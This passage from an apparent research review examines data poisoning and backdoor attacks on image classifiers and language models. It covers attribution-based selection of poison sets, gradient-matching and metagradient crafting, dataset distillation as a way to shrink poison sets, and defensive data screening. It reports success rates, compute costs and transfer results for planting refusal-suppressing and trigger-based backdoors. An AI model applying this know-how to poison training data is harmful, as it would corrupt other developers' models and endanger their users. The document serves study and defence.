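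Results varied by about 7 points either way between random seeds. Both 72 and 46 per cent are the best of several results, so luck probably raised both, but the 26-point gap is too large for seed variation to explain. Hiding a model's parameters therefore prevents direct attribution, but an attacker can still select effective poison sets. The search requires hundreds of fine-tuning jobs, which a provider could notice or limit. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since Muhamed and colleagues estimate that renting enough for one small-scale search on Llama 3 8B, with 1,500 runs, would cost $75 to $150.

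An attacker could instead search on a proxy model and hope that the sets it finds also work on the target model. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets that the learned search had found on Llama 3 8B and ten random sets, and tried them on nine other models. The best learned set was stronger than the best random set on six of the nine models for refusal, six for harmful requests and four for the command.

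That makes 16 wins out of 27, and 27 coin tosses would give at least 16 heads more than one time in five. The comparison also used the loss on the planted answer, not the attack success rate. Many of the differences were tiny, and the few large ones went in both directions. For example, the selected sets did much better than random ones on one small Llama model in the command setting, and much worse on Mistral 7B. These results are weak evidence that a set that is strong for one model is strong for others.

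Muhamed and colleagues computed TRAK scores separately on ten models and tried each model's selected set on all ten. In all three settings, no model's own TRAK selection was the best one for it. If the match between models made no difference, a model's own selection should have been the best in about three of the 30 cases. The result fits better with the scores being too inaccurate for access to the right model to matter than with the paper's conclusion that influence is specific to each model, which should have given a model's own scores an advantage.

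### How robust are the results?

In the main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues used all the training data for every parameter update. This makes a trial run exactly repeatable, so differences between poison sets can't be due to chance in training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small random batches, and its results vary from run to run. A search with 1,500 repeatable runs might find sets that work well under one training procedure and less well under any other.

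They checked for this by retraining with small batches and five random seeds. In all three settings, the sets from the learned search still did better on average than the best attribution sets, but results varied substantially between seeds.

They also doubled the amount of clean data while keeping the poison sets the same. This eliminated every attack under the repeatable procedure, but some attacks survived with small batches, and one reached 71 per cent with a particular seed. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that extra clean data has removed the danger. The eliminated attacks don't contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that clean data dilutes poison very little, since these poison sets were barely large enough to work before the doubling.

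Muhamed and colleagues did not test their poison sets against active defences, such as methods that look for suspicious examples or activations. They searched only for sets with a high success rate and did not consider how easy a set would be to detect, so the strongest sets could be more or less conspicuous than random ones. They also did not study poisoning during pretraining or in training on human preferences.

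### Selection in images and preference data

The idea that some poisoned examples are more effective than others comes from research on image classifiers. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) used repeated trial runs to choose which images to poison. The selected sets matched the success rate of random ones with 47 to 75 per cent as many poisoned images. Random selection was given the same computing time, a control that many later experiments lack. The benefit looks smaller when the number of poisoned images is kept the same, with selection raising the success rate by about 2 to 5 points.

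Researchers disagreed about how well such selections carry over to other training setups. Xia and colleagues found that theirs still beat random sets when the victim used a different network design or training procedure. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, argued that selection by trial runs can become less effective when the victim trains differently. They ranked images by a score that needed no trial runs, but the 500 highest-ranked images did worse than 500 random ones, which they blamed on a lack of variety. When they drew at random from a larger group of high-scoring images, the selection beat a purely random one.

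*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) criticised an earlier method for filtering a fixed-size pool and ignoring the rest of the dataset. The paper proposed learning the selection and the model together.

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. An attacker can poison a pair by marking the other answer as better. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which pairs to poison. A ranking based on gradients beat random choice, but a simpler score that used only the model's output probabilities did better still. Poisoning the 0.5 per cent of the data chosen by this score made Llama 2 about as harmful as poisoning 4 per cent at random.

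Adding gradients to the simpler score made small poison sets weaker. On a measure of harm based on a separate rating model, the result after the longest training fell from 1.62 to 0.55 when the attacker poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, and from 4.57 to 2.82 at 1 per cent. At 4 per cent, it made almost no difference. The gradient ranking favoured examples close to the average gradient of the whole group, which are probably similar to one another, so redundancy could be the reason. But spreading the selection over different topics did not help either. (This was also not a test of gradient similarity in the usual sense, because the average gradient does not represent the attacker's target behaviour.)

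The top examples also differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent.

A more recent experiment found a consistent but modest benefit from gradient scores. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned preference data for models that process images and text. They altered the images, then used a gradient score to choose which altered examples to include. In three tasks, the chosen examples had success rates of 79.8, 66.5 and 98.0 per cent, compared with 74.2, 59.5 and 91.8 per cent for random choices from the same altered pool, a gain of 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Most of the effect came from how Jian and Yang altered the images, since random alterations of the same maximum size produced success rates of 2.5 per cent or less.

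## Can influence estimates and gradient matching craft stronger poisons?

An attacker who crafts poisons is not limited to an existing pool of examples and can keep altering an example until it has the intended effect. This has worked on image classifiers since 2017. Results on language models are much weaker. In the experiments that compared crafted examples with the same number of plain examples of the unwanted behaviour, the crafted ones had less effect.

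### From scoring an example to changing it

Koh and Liang extended the influence function to edits by treating an edit as a swap, in which the altered example z′ takes the place of the original z. With n training examples, the parameters shift by

Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ₀) − ∇L(z, θ₀)]

In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the best prediction was 10 and the Hessian was 2. If someone changes the 30 to 25, the gradient for that number goes from −40 to −30, and the formula gives a shift of −10 ÷ (5 × 2) = −1. The new mean is 9, so the estimate is exact. This swap leaves the curvature unchanged, whereas removing the 30 changed it and made that estimate off by 1.

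With images, the same mathematics estimates how much a small change to each pixel of a training image would raise the loss on a chosen test image. An attacker can then shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss.

Koh and Liang tried this on a classifier trained to tell dogs from fish with 1,800 photographs. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for a change to the training data that would make the model misclassify it. Altering one training image was enough in 57 per cent of cases, altering two in 77 per cent, and altering ten in all but one case. They also altered one training image to target 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, and the model then misclassified 16 of them.

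These conditions suited the method. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier with the single minimum that the influence function assumes. There were only two classes, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data. The changes to each image were too small to see, but saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format would have erased them, because the altered pixels rounded to the same values as the originals.

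### Why aligned gradients can stand in for retraining

The attacker's problem is harder when the whole network trains from scratch, because every candidate change to the data leads to a different trained model, and trying them all would take far too much training. MetaPoison, an attack from early 2020, instead simulated a few training steps on many models at once. By one estimate, this took as much computation as 8,893 passes over the training data.

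*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) replaced the simulation with a condition on gradients. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The attacker could add the photograph to the training data with the label "dog", but anyone who checked the labels would notice. The mislabelled photograph would affect the model only through its gradient. If the attacker can alter some correctly labelled pictures of dogs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction, training on them will move the parameters in nearly the same way.

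For a short training step with learning rate η, the loss on the mislabelled otter changes by approximately

−η × g_target · g_train

where g_target is the gradient on the mislabelled otter and g_train is the gradient on the training data. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3) and the learning rate is 0.01, the loss falls by 0.01 × (12 + 12) = 0.24. As long as the dot product stays positive and the steps are short, every step that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker therefore doesn't need to simulate training, because the victim's own training does the work.

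TracIn uses the same dot product to credit training examples for past changes in a model. Gradient matching alters the examples to increase that dot product. Geiping and colleagues used cosine similarity instead because gradient lengths vary greatly over a training run.

Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are short enough, training approaches a point where small parameter changes no longer lower the attacker's loss. The first assumption is the weak point, because they calculated the alterations for one fixed set of parameters, while a new model passes through many others as it trains. In their experiment, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it was positive only in the early phase.

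The paper became known for its attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Small changes to 0.05 per cent of the images made a newly trained network give the chosen photograph the attacker's label in 80 per cent of tests. Preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. The attack was the first of its kind to work on networks trained from scratch on the full dataset.

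Witches' Brew worked better when the victim's network resembled the attacker's. On a benchmark of small photographs, it succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the network design used to prepare the poisoned images, 36 per cent against a similar design and 8 per cent against a less similar one. The best earlier attack averaged under 3 per cent on the same benchmark. Preparing the images on all three designs raised the lowest success rate to 35 per cent, so keeping a network's design secret offers limited protection if an attacker can guess the likely candidates.

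Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing their design. They tested one photograph in five training runs. The intended label was among the model's top five answers every time but was the top answer only once.

### Tracing the effect through a whole training run

Gradient matching relies on the alignment at one point in training. A metagradient is more direct because it is the gradient of the final result with respect to the training data, calculated back through every training step. MAGIC, the accurate but slow attribution method described earlier, uses the same calculation.

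*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used metagradients to poison training data and make an image classifier less accurate overall. This is harder than changing one answer, because most of the data is still clean and counteracts the poison. Earlier attacks that altered a given percentage of the data had struggled to reduce a deep network's accuracy by more than that many percentage points.

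Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5 per cent. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network achieves on clean data. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 point under the same rules. Each test used a fresh model and reshuffled data, so the attack did not depend on knowing the victim's starting parameters or data order.

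The damage depended partly on the training procedure. Metagradients need the same smooth training procedure as MAGIC, so Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the network. When they put the same poisoned images into an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. About 70 per cent of the damage remained when the attacker had no control over the procedure.

The attack could change the images' labels and set their pixels to any valid values, even if the images no longer looked normal. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a small share of the data can do, but not whether someone who looked at the poisoned images would notice anything wrong.

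### *Infusion*: editing examples with modern influence estimates

Koh and Liang's method was accurate partly because they retrained only one layer. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested in *Infusion* whether using influence estimates to edit training data also works when the whole network is trained. They estimated influence with the EK-FAC approximation. They trained a small classifier on 45,000 photographs in ten classes. For each test, they chose a photograph and a class, then used the influence estimates to pick 100 training images and alter them so that the model would assign the photograph to that class. They then repeated the last of the ten passes over the training data with the altered images in place.

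The experiment paired each of 200 photographs with all ten classes as targets. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 runs, by an average of 23 percentage points. The share of runs in which the target class was the model's top choice rose from 10 to 37 per cent.

Before any editing, 10 per cent of the runs already counted as successes because one of the ten classes was always the answer the model already gave. In the other 1,800 runs, the edits changed the model's answer 547 times, or 30 per cent of the time. The probability rose in every run, which is strong evidence that the estimates point in the right direction, but in most cases the rise was too small to change the answer.

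Rosser and colleagues compared the edits with simpler methods in 50 runs each. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the influence estimates did contribute to the result. The edits also did much better than a single copy of the photograph with the wanted label. But replacing the same 100 training images with 100 such copies worked better than editing them, although the edits came close in some runs. For an attacker who only wants strength, mislabelled copies are simpler and more effective. The edits are useful when someone might notice a hundred copies of one photograph.

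The effect also weakened with longer retraining. In the main experiment, the model made nine passes over clean data before a final pass that included the edited images. When Rosser and colleagues started from earlier checkpoints and trained for longer on the edited data, the target class generally gained less. Influence functions describe small changes around a finished model, and a model that trains for longer can move further from that point. Someone who poisons a public dataset cannot control when a developer's model will train on it.

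Edits prepared on one network design sometimes worked on another, though Rosser and colleagues call this transfer weak and inconsistent. They often saw gains of 20 to 50 points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. However, these are the best results for each pair of classes, and the edits transferred poorly for many pairs.

### Why text is harder

With text, a gradient might show that the numbers representing a word should move slightly, but there is usually no word at the new position. The attacker has to substitute a real word, which may have a quite different effect. The substitution is also too large a change for the formula to be reliable, since influence estimates are most accurate for small changes. Koh and Liang noted that their swap formula could apply to text, but they did not test it.

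Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, addressed this problem by using gradients to guide a search over word replacements. They wanted to make a sentiment classifier label any sentence containing a chosen phrase as positive. None of their crafted examples contained the phrase, so a developer who noticed the fault could not find the poisoned examples by searching for the phrase.

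With 50 crafted examples among about 67,000 ordinary ones, the model misclassified 49 per cent of negative sentences containing one of the phrases. With 50 plain examples that did contain the phrase, it misclassified 100 per cent, as it did for all three phrases that Wallace and colleagues tested. The crafted examples were also weaker when they fine-tuned a language model on dialogue. After training on 150 of them, nearly 20 per cent of what the model wrote about a certain product was negative. Crafting made the poison harder to trace but much weaker, and many of the crafted examples still looked unnatural because they were ungrammatical.

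Influence estimates are also less accurate for language models. Muhamed and colleagues found that rewriting poisoned examples to raise their TRAK scores strengthened only one of three backdoors. Rosser and colleagues also got much worse results in *Infusion* when they moved from images to text. They trained a language model with 8 million parameters on 2.1 million short children's stories, then tried to make it predict the name of one animal where another belonged. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last stretch of training, changing about a tenth of the tokens in each.

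Across 90 pairs of animals, the target animal's probability rose more than that of the other animals, a statistically significant difference. But the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1 per cent of the positions tested, so a user would almost never see the effect. The edits themselves were not subtle, since replacing the words turned some passages into nonsense.

This experiment had several difficulties at once, including weaker estimates, discrete words and a smaller share of edited data. Another experiment in the paper largely isolates the effect of a model's confidence. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tried to make the model use a different shift from the one in its instructions. They avoided the problem of discrete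 symbols by changing the numbers that represent each letter inside the model, which an attacker who supplies text could not do.

Even with this advantage, the attack rarely changed the model's answer. In one case, the wanted cipher gained 2.24 in log-probability relative to the correct one, more than any other alternative did. If the logarithm is natural, it became about nine times as likely relative to the correct answer. But its probability had started out tiny and was still small, and the model remained confident in the correct answer.

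Rosser and colleagues conclude that the method mainly amplifies behaviour a model has already learned. They point out that large language models learn many abilities in pretraining, some undesirable, so such an attack may have more to amplify in them. They haven't tested this on a large model, and they say there is no good evidence that their current attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

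### Gradient matching through a whole pretraining run

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that gradient matching on text can survive pretraining. Its method is meant to help dataset owners prove that someone trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and leaves them out of the dataset, but adds texts whose gradients match the gradient of the secret pair. If a model later gives the secret response to the secret prompt, it almost certainly trained on that dataset.

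Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The crafted texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. The models learned the secrets even though they started from different parameters than the model used to craft the texts. For the largest model, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change.

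This tiny probability shows how certain the owner can be, not how strongly the model has learned the behaviour. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has only a 0.04 per cent chance of being among a model's 20 most likely next tokens, so even a few hits are very strong evidence. But a token in 20th place counts as a hit even though the model would rarely produce it, so these results can't be compared with attack success rates.

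Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better than gradient matching, just as explicit examples worked better in the experiments by Wallace and by Rosser. There is also no sign that crafting reduced the amount of poison needed. For the largest model, 0.005 per cent of the 10 billion training tokens is 500,000 tokens, while the 250 plainly poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000. This comparison is rough because the planted behaviours were very different.

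The crafted texts were also easy to detect. A standard text-quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would catch them too. They did not try to make the texts look natural, and they warn that later methods might.

An attacker who can't inspect the victim's model faces another obstacle that doesn't arise with images. Language models split text into tokens, and different models may use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can become a different sequence of tokens with a different gradient. Crafted texts transferred between the three model sizes, but all three used the same tokenizer, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test others. Keeping a model closed may not help much here, because some providers of closed models publish their tokenizers. The computation the method requires is a bigger barrier, since they first had to train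 a clean model similar to the one they wanted to affect.

### Crafted text that reads normally

More recently, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) produced crafted text that looks ordinary. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, they trained one language model to write training data for another, rather than editing words. The writing model paraphrased Wikipedia articles. Metagradients estimated how much each paraphrase moved the other model towards a chosen goal, and reinforcement learning rewarded the writing model accordingly. This avoids the problem of discrete words, because the writing model always produces real text and only its parameters have to change gradually.

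Thrush and colleagues chose strange goals to test how much control this gave them. In one experiment, they wanted training on the paraphrases to produce a QR code in GPT-2's parameters. After training, they coloured each parameter in a 21 by 21 block according to whether it had gone up or down, and the result was a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a pattern of 42 parameters, the paraphrases still read like normal rewrites of Wikipedia articles.

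Simpler influence estimates failed at the same task. One, the dot product of two gradients, leaves out the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Thrush and colleagues succeeded only with metagradients that accounted for Adam, though following a single training step was enough. For the 42-parameter pattern, only metagradients that followed all 96 steps gave a perfect result, and only on the second attempt. Attribution scores that take little compute may therefore be too crude for this kind of precise control.

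The experiment demonstrates precision more than potency. The writing model produced all of GPT-2's new training data, about 98,000 paraphrases, to set the direction in which 441 parameters changed. An attacker who poisons a small share of someone else's dataset would have to achieve the effect with far fewer examples, while the clean data pulls the parameters in other directions. Thrush and colleagues warn that similar methods could produce subtle poisons that give a model particular biases or behaviours, but they neither tried to plant a harmful behaviour nor mixed their paraphrases with clean data.

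## What does dataset distillation show about shrinking a poison set?

Researchers have replaced 60,000 ordinary training images with ten synthetic ones and lost only a few points of accuracy. No public study appears to have shown that an attacker could shrink a poison set for a large language model as drastically, and even on ordinary data, distillation works much less well outside the conditions that produced the best results.

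### Ten images in place of 60,000

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Dataset distillation adjusts the data instead. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, it looks for the synthetic dataset S that minimises

L(real data, θ₀ − η ∇L(S, θ₀))

where L is the loss, θ₀ stands for the model's starting parameters and η is the learning rate. The second term in the brackets is the model after one training step on S. The formula therefore measures how badly a model trained only on synthetic data does on the real data. All the synthetic examples change together, so the method takes account of interactions that scores for single examples miss.

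In the clinic model, for example, the prediction starts at 20 minutes and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose the real records average 35 minutes. A single synthetic record of 95 minutes has a gradient of 2 × (20 − 95) = −150, so one step on it moves the prediction to 35, the same value that training on all the real records would reach. This works even if no patient ever waited 95 minutes. But if the model had started at 30, the same record would have moved the prediction to 43.

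Wang and colleagues had the same problem with handwritten digits. Ten synthetic images, one for each digit, trained a small network to 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for the 60,000 real images. This worked only for one particular set of starting parameters. With random starting parameters, 100 synthetic images gave an average of 79.5 per cent (standard deviation 8.1 points). A much simpler method, which groups similar real images and trains on the average of each group, gave 76.4 per cent. On small colour photographs, 100 synthetic images gave 54 per cent with known starting parameters and 37 per cent with random ones, while the full dataset gave about 80 per cent.

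They also proved that, for linear models, a synthetic dataset needs at least as many examples as the model has parameters if it has to match the full dataset in a single training step from every possible starting point. Real starting points vary less than that, so the limit overstates how many examples are needed in practice, but it explains why a tiny dataset can't work for every model.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, got better results with randomly initialized networks. They adjusted the synthetic images until their gradients matched those of the real images at successive points in training. Geiping and colleagues used the same principle to craft poisons. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on each set.

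| Dataset | Images | Random real | Synthetic | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 64.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Digits | 100 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Digits | 500 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Photographs | 10 | 14.4% | 28.3% | 84.8% |
| Photographs | 100 | 26.0% | 44.9% | 84.8% |
| Photographs | 500 | 43.4% | 53.9% | 84.8% |

How far a dataset can be shrunk depends on what is in it. Training on 500 synthetic images lowers accuracy by less than a point for handwritten digits, which are all rather alike, but by 31 points for the more varied photographs. For the digits, distillation also had little advantage over randomly chosen images once the set was large enough for those to work well.

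### Distilled text

Distillation came later to text and is still done at a much smaller scale. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, found that most studies used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and that none distilled with a model of more than 1.5 billion parameters. Early methods produced embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, rather than text, and a model with different embeddings can't use them.

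Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, produced readable sentences. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify film reviews. Its accuracy was 69.6 per cent before fine-tuning and 91.2 per cent after training on 1,000 real reviews.

| Examples | Random real reviews | Best of three ways to choose real reviews | Synthetic reviews |
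|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.6% | 76.6% | 87.0% |
| 20 | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

Five synthetic reviews did far better than five real ones, but with 100 of each, the difference was negligible. The model could also do much of the task before it saw any examples, so five good ones may mainly have shown it what kind of answer to give. By contrast, an attacker usually wants the model to do something it doesn't already do.

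Newer work confirms that distillation is most useful when very few examples remain. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compressed 50 real texts into five synthetic ones without using the correct answers. Across five classification tasks, Phi-1.5 scored an average of 10.2 points higher with the synthetic texts than with the best competing selection of five real ones. The synthetic texts brought no gain on the hardest task, recognising emotions in tweets.

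Results are weaker for instruction data, which is closer to what fine-tuning customers upload. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced a dataset of 100,000 examples to 5,000, with learned tokens added to the real text. On school science questions, the model scored 51.1 per cent without this training, 54.9 after training on the full dataset and 51.8 after training on the distilled set. Even with 5,000 examples, the distilled set therefore produced less than a fifth of the full dataset's improvement. With a larger mixture of data, it produced about half. The gains are small enough that chance could greatly affect these fractions.

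### Poisoning a distilled dataset is not distilling a poison

Most published security research on dataset distillation studies attackers who distil an ordinary dataset, rather than a poison set, and plant a backdoor in the small synthetic version before passing it on. Models trained on that version pick up the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) presents the first attacks of this kind, on images, and reports that the defences it tested could not effectively stop them. *Dark Distillation* (2025) reports that an attacker can also plant a backdoor in a finished distilled dataset without seeing the original data. This finding contradicts a common belief that distilled datasets are inherently resistant to backdoors.

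These findings matter to anyone who downloads a distilled dataset, but they don't show that distillation reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. One of them is that a trigger in the original data does not always survive distillation, so compressing a poisoned dataset can remove the behaviour that the poison was meant to plant. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023) offers a theory of why some backdoors survive and others become too diluted to work.

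The closest published experiment to distilling a poison is in the original 2018 paper. Wang and colleagues made a few synthetic images to attack well-trained classifiers. After a single training step on these images, the classifiers mistook one class for another but still classified other images accurately. The attack also worked on networks that weren't used to make the images. Some sets of mislabelled real images did about as well on handwritten digits, but the synthetic images did much better than every alternative on photographs.

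This shows that a small synthetic set can do concentrated damage to an image classifier. But the training step used only the malicious images, with no clean data to counteract them, and Wang and colleagues optimised the learning rate along with the images. Someone who contributes data to another person's training run normally can't exclude the clean data or set the learning rate. Wang and colleagues also optimised the images directly for misclassification instead of starting from a larger poison set, so the experiment can't show how far an existing set would shrink.

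### Would a poison set shrink in the same way?

Dependence on the starting model is a smaller obstacle when a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the attacker then knows the starting parameters.

Even with a known start, a distilled dataset may teach only part of what the original does. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on distilled photographs with networks trained on real ones, either on the full dataset but stopped early or on a small random part of it. At equal accuracy, the networks trained on distilled data made predictions more like those of the networks stopped early. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on real photographs and tested it on distilled ones during training. It stopped getting better at recognising the distilled images about halfway through, but kept improving on real ones. If the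 same is true of text, distillation would suit behaviours that a model learns quickly and lose those that take long training. Nobody has tested this on a backdoor in a language model.

Distilled images can train models other than the one used to make them, but less effectively. Zhao and colleagues distilled ten images of digits using a convolutional network, a common design for image tasks, and trained four other convolutional designs on them. These reached between 83 and 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent for the original design. Images distilled with a simpler kind of network worked much less well, and one design trained on them reached only 53 per cent.

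For text, Nguyen and colleagues used Phi-1.5 to make 20 synthetic examples for each of three tasks, then fine-tuned two other models on them. The synthetic examples beat random real ones in five of six cases. Their average lead was 7.1 points on Phi-1.5 itself, but only 2.1 on a small Llama model and 0.5 on OPT-1.3B, a Meta model similar in size to Phi-1.5. UniDetox, a method by Lu and colleagues, gave a more encouraging result for transfer. According to a review by Ogawa and colleagues, it used a version of GPT-2 to write a synthetic dataset that made three larger models of other designs less toxic.

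Requiring text to be readable is no longer a clear obstacle, at least for simple classification. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, readable examples gave 9.2 points higher accuracy than strings of unrelated words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on synthetic embeddings that looked like gibberish when converted to words. The models did about as well as with real text, and sometimes better.

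The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues trained the model directly on the embeddings, not on the converted words. Nguyen and colleagues had to use actual words, and they lost information when they chose the nearest ones without regard to meaning. An attacker can't submit embeddings to a fine-tuning service that accepts only text. The synthetic sets were also the same size as the real ones, so this experiment did not shrink the data, and Zhang and colleagues left transfer between models to future work.

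Images have a similar restriction. Some distilled images contain pixel values that an ordinary image file can't hold. When Yang and colleagues clipped one method's pixel values to the normal range, accuracy fell from 58 to 44 per cent.

Dilution by clean data is the hardest obstacle to judge. Distillation experiments usually train a model on the synthetic data alone, while a poison set often has to work inside a much larger ordinary dataset. When Yang and colleagues started with ten distilled photographs per class and added between two and 50 real ones, the network's accuracy fell. Adding real images to other real images raised it. Distilled examples can therefore lose much of their value when mixed with real data, and a distilled poison set might weaken in the same way.

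However, the real and distilled photographs in that experiment covered the same ten classes, so they could interfere with each other directly. Clean data did much less to weaken the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and it is unclear whether a distilled poison set would behave more like those backdoors or like the distilled photographs. The text experiments don't help answer this, because both Nguyen and colleagues and Pakdamansavoji and colleagues fine-tuned only on the synthetic examples.

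The review by Ogawa and colleagues covers no attempt to distil a poison set, and the newer text studies by Pakdamansavoji and by Zhang concern ordinary tasks. This may only mean that few people have tried, or that those who tried haven't published. The easiest cases may also leave little to shrink, since the poison sets in Muhamed and colleagues' small-scale experiments had only two to five examples.

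## How well do the same tools help defenders?

Defenders have used attribution scores to make fine-tuned models harder to jailbreak and to trace faults back to planted examples. Their task is easier than the attacker's in one respect, because they only have to tell harmful examples from ordinary ones. An attacker who already has a pool of harmful examples has to work out which are strongest.

### From a reference behaviour to a cleaner dataset

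The defender first chooses a reference behaviour, which may be one bad answer the model has given or a large collection of unsafe answers. An attribution method then scores every training example against it. The defender removes the highest-ranked examples, or asks people to review them, and retrains the model on what is left. The defender then tests the new model for both the unwanted behaviour and ordinary ability. Both retraining and testing are needed to know whether the removed examples caused the problem.

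False alarms are common because poisoned examples are rare. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the clean examples. It flags 45 poisoned examples and about 498 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, is only 8 per cent. In general,

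share of data removed = poisoned share × recall ÷ precision

Here that comes to about 5 per cent of the dataset. Losing that much may hardly affect the model, but reading 543 flagged examples to find 45 takes a lot of time. Low precision is therefore a bigger problem for human review than for automatic removal.

### Screening data before training

Reddy and colleagues used their simplified version of LoRIF to screen Tulu 3, the public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples that they scored in about an hour. They used 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset as the reference. They then removed the 20 per cent of Tulu 3 whose gradients aligned most closely with those of the unsafe answers and called the rest SafeTulu.

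They then fine-tuned four models on each version of the data, with three runs each. Their main test was GCG, a jailbreak that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and the table shows how often it succeeded. Every filter removed 20 per cent of the data. The judge was a language model that rated the text of each example for safety. The fifth column uses the gradient ranking that He and colleagues published in 2024.

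| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | 2024 ranking | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a cut of up to 22 per cent, a relative figure for Qwen, against which the jailbreak's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The relative cut was larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but random removal accounted for part of it. Against a second jailbreak, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

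Removing more data did not always help. With Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell to 35.0 per cent when 5 per cent of the data was removed, to 33.7 at 10 per cent and to 30.3 at 20 per cent. At 40 per cent it rose to 39.0, slightly above the rate with no filtering. The judge's benefit peaked earlier, at 10 per cent. Reddy and colleagues explain these reversals by suggesting that a filter which runs out of damaging examples starts to discard ones that support the model's safeguards. A defender cannot tell the right cutoff from the scores alone, and so also needs trial runs.

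SafeTulu is evidence about ordinary data, not an attack, because nobody had planted anything in Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues studied a case closer to an attack, emergent misalignment. They took two models trained on insecure code, collected their harmful answers on other subjects, and checked whether 6,000 insecure code examples aligned with those answers more closely than 6,000 matched secure ones. The AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, where 0.5 is chance.

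When they repeated the test on the same models before the insecure-code training, the AUCs were 0.552 and 0.431. The gradients therefore helped explain the damage afterwards but would have given almost no warning of it.

Activation scores can also screen data. The two filters called DataShield both look for examples that push a model from refusal towards compliance. Models trained on the examples that Zhang and colleagues' filter ranked lowest kept their refusals nearly intact. That filter calculates its score at the single layer where compliant and refusing answers differ most along the compliance direction, relative to the variation within each group.

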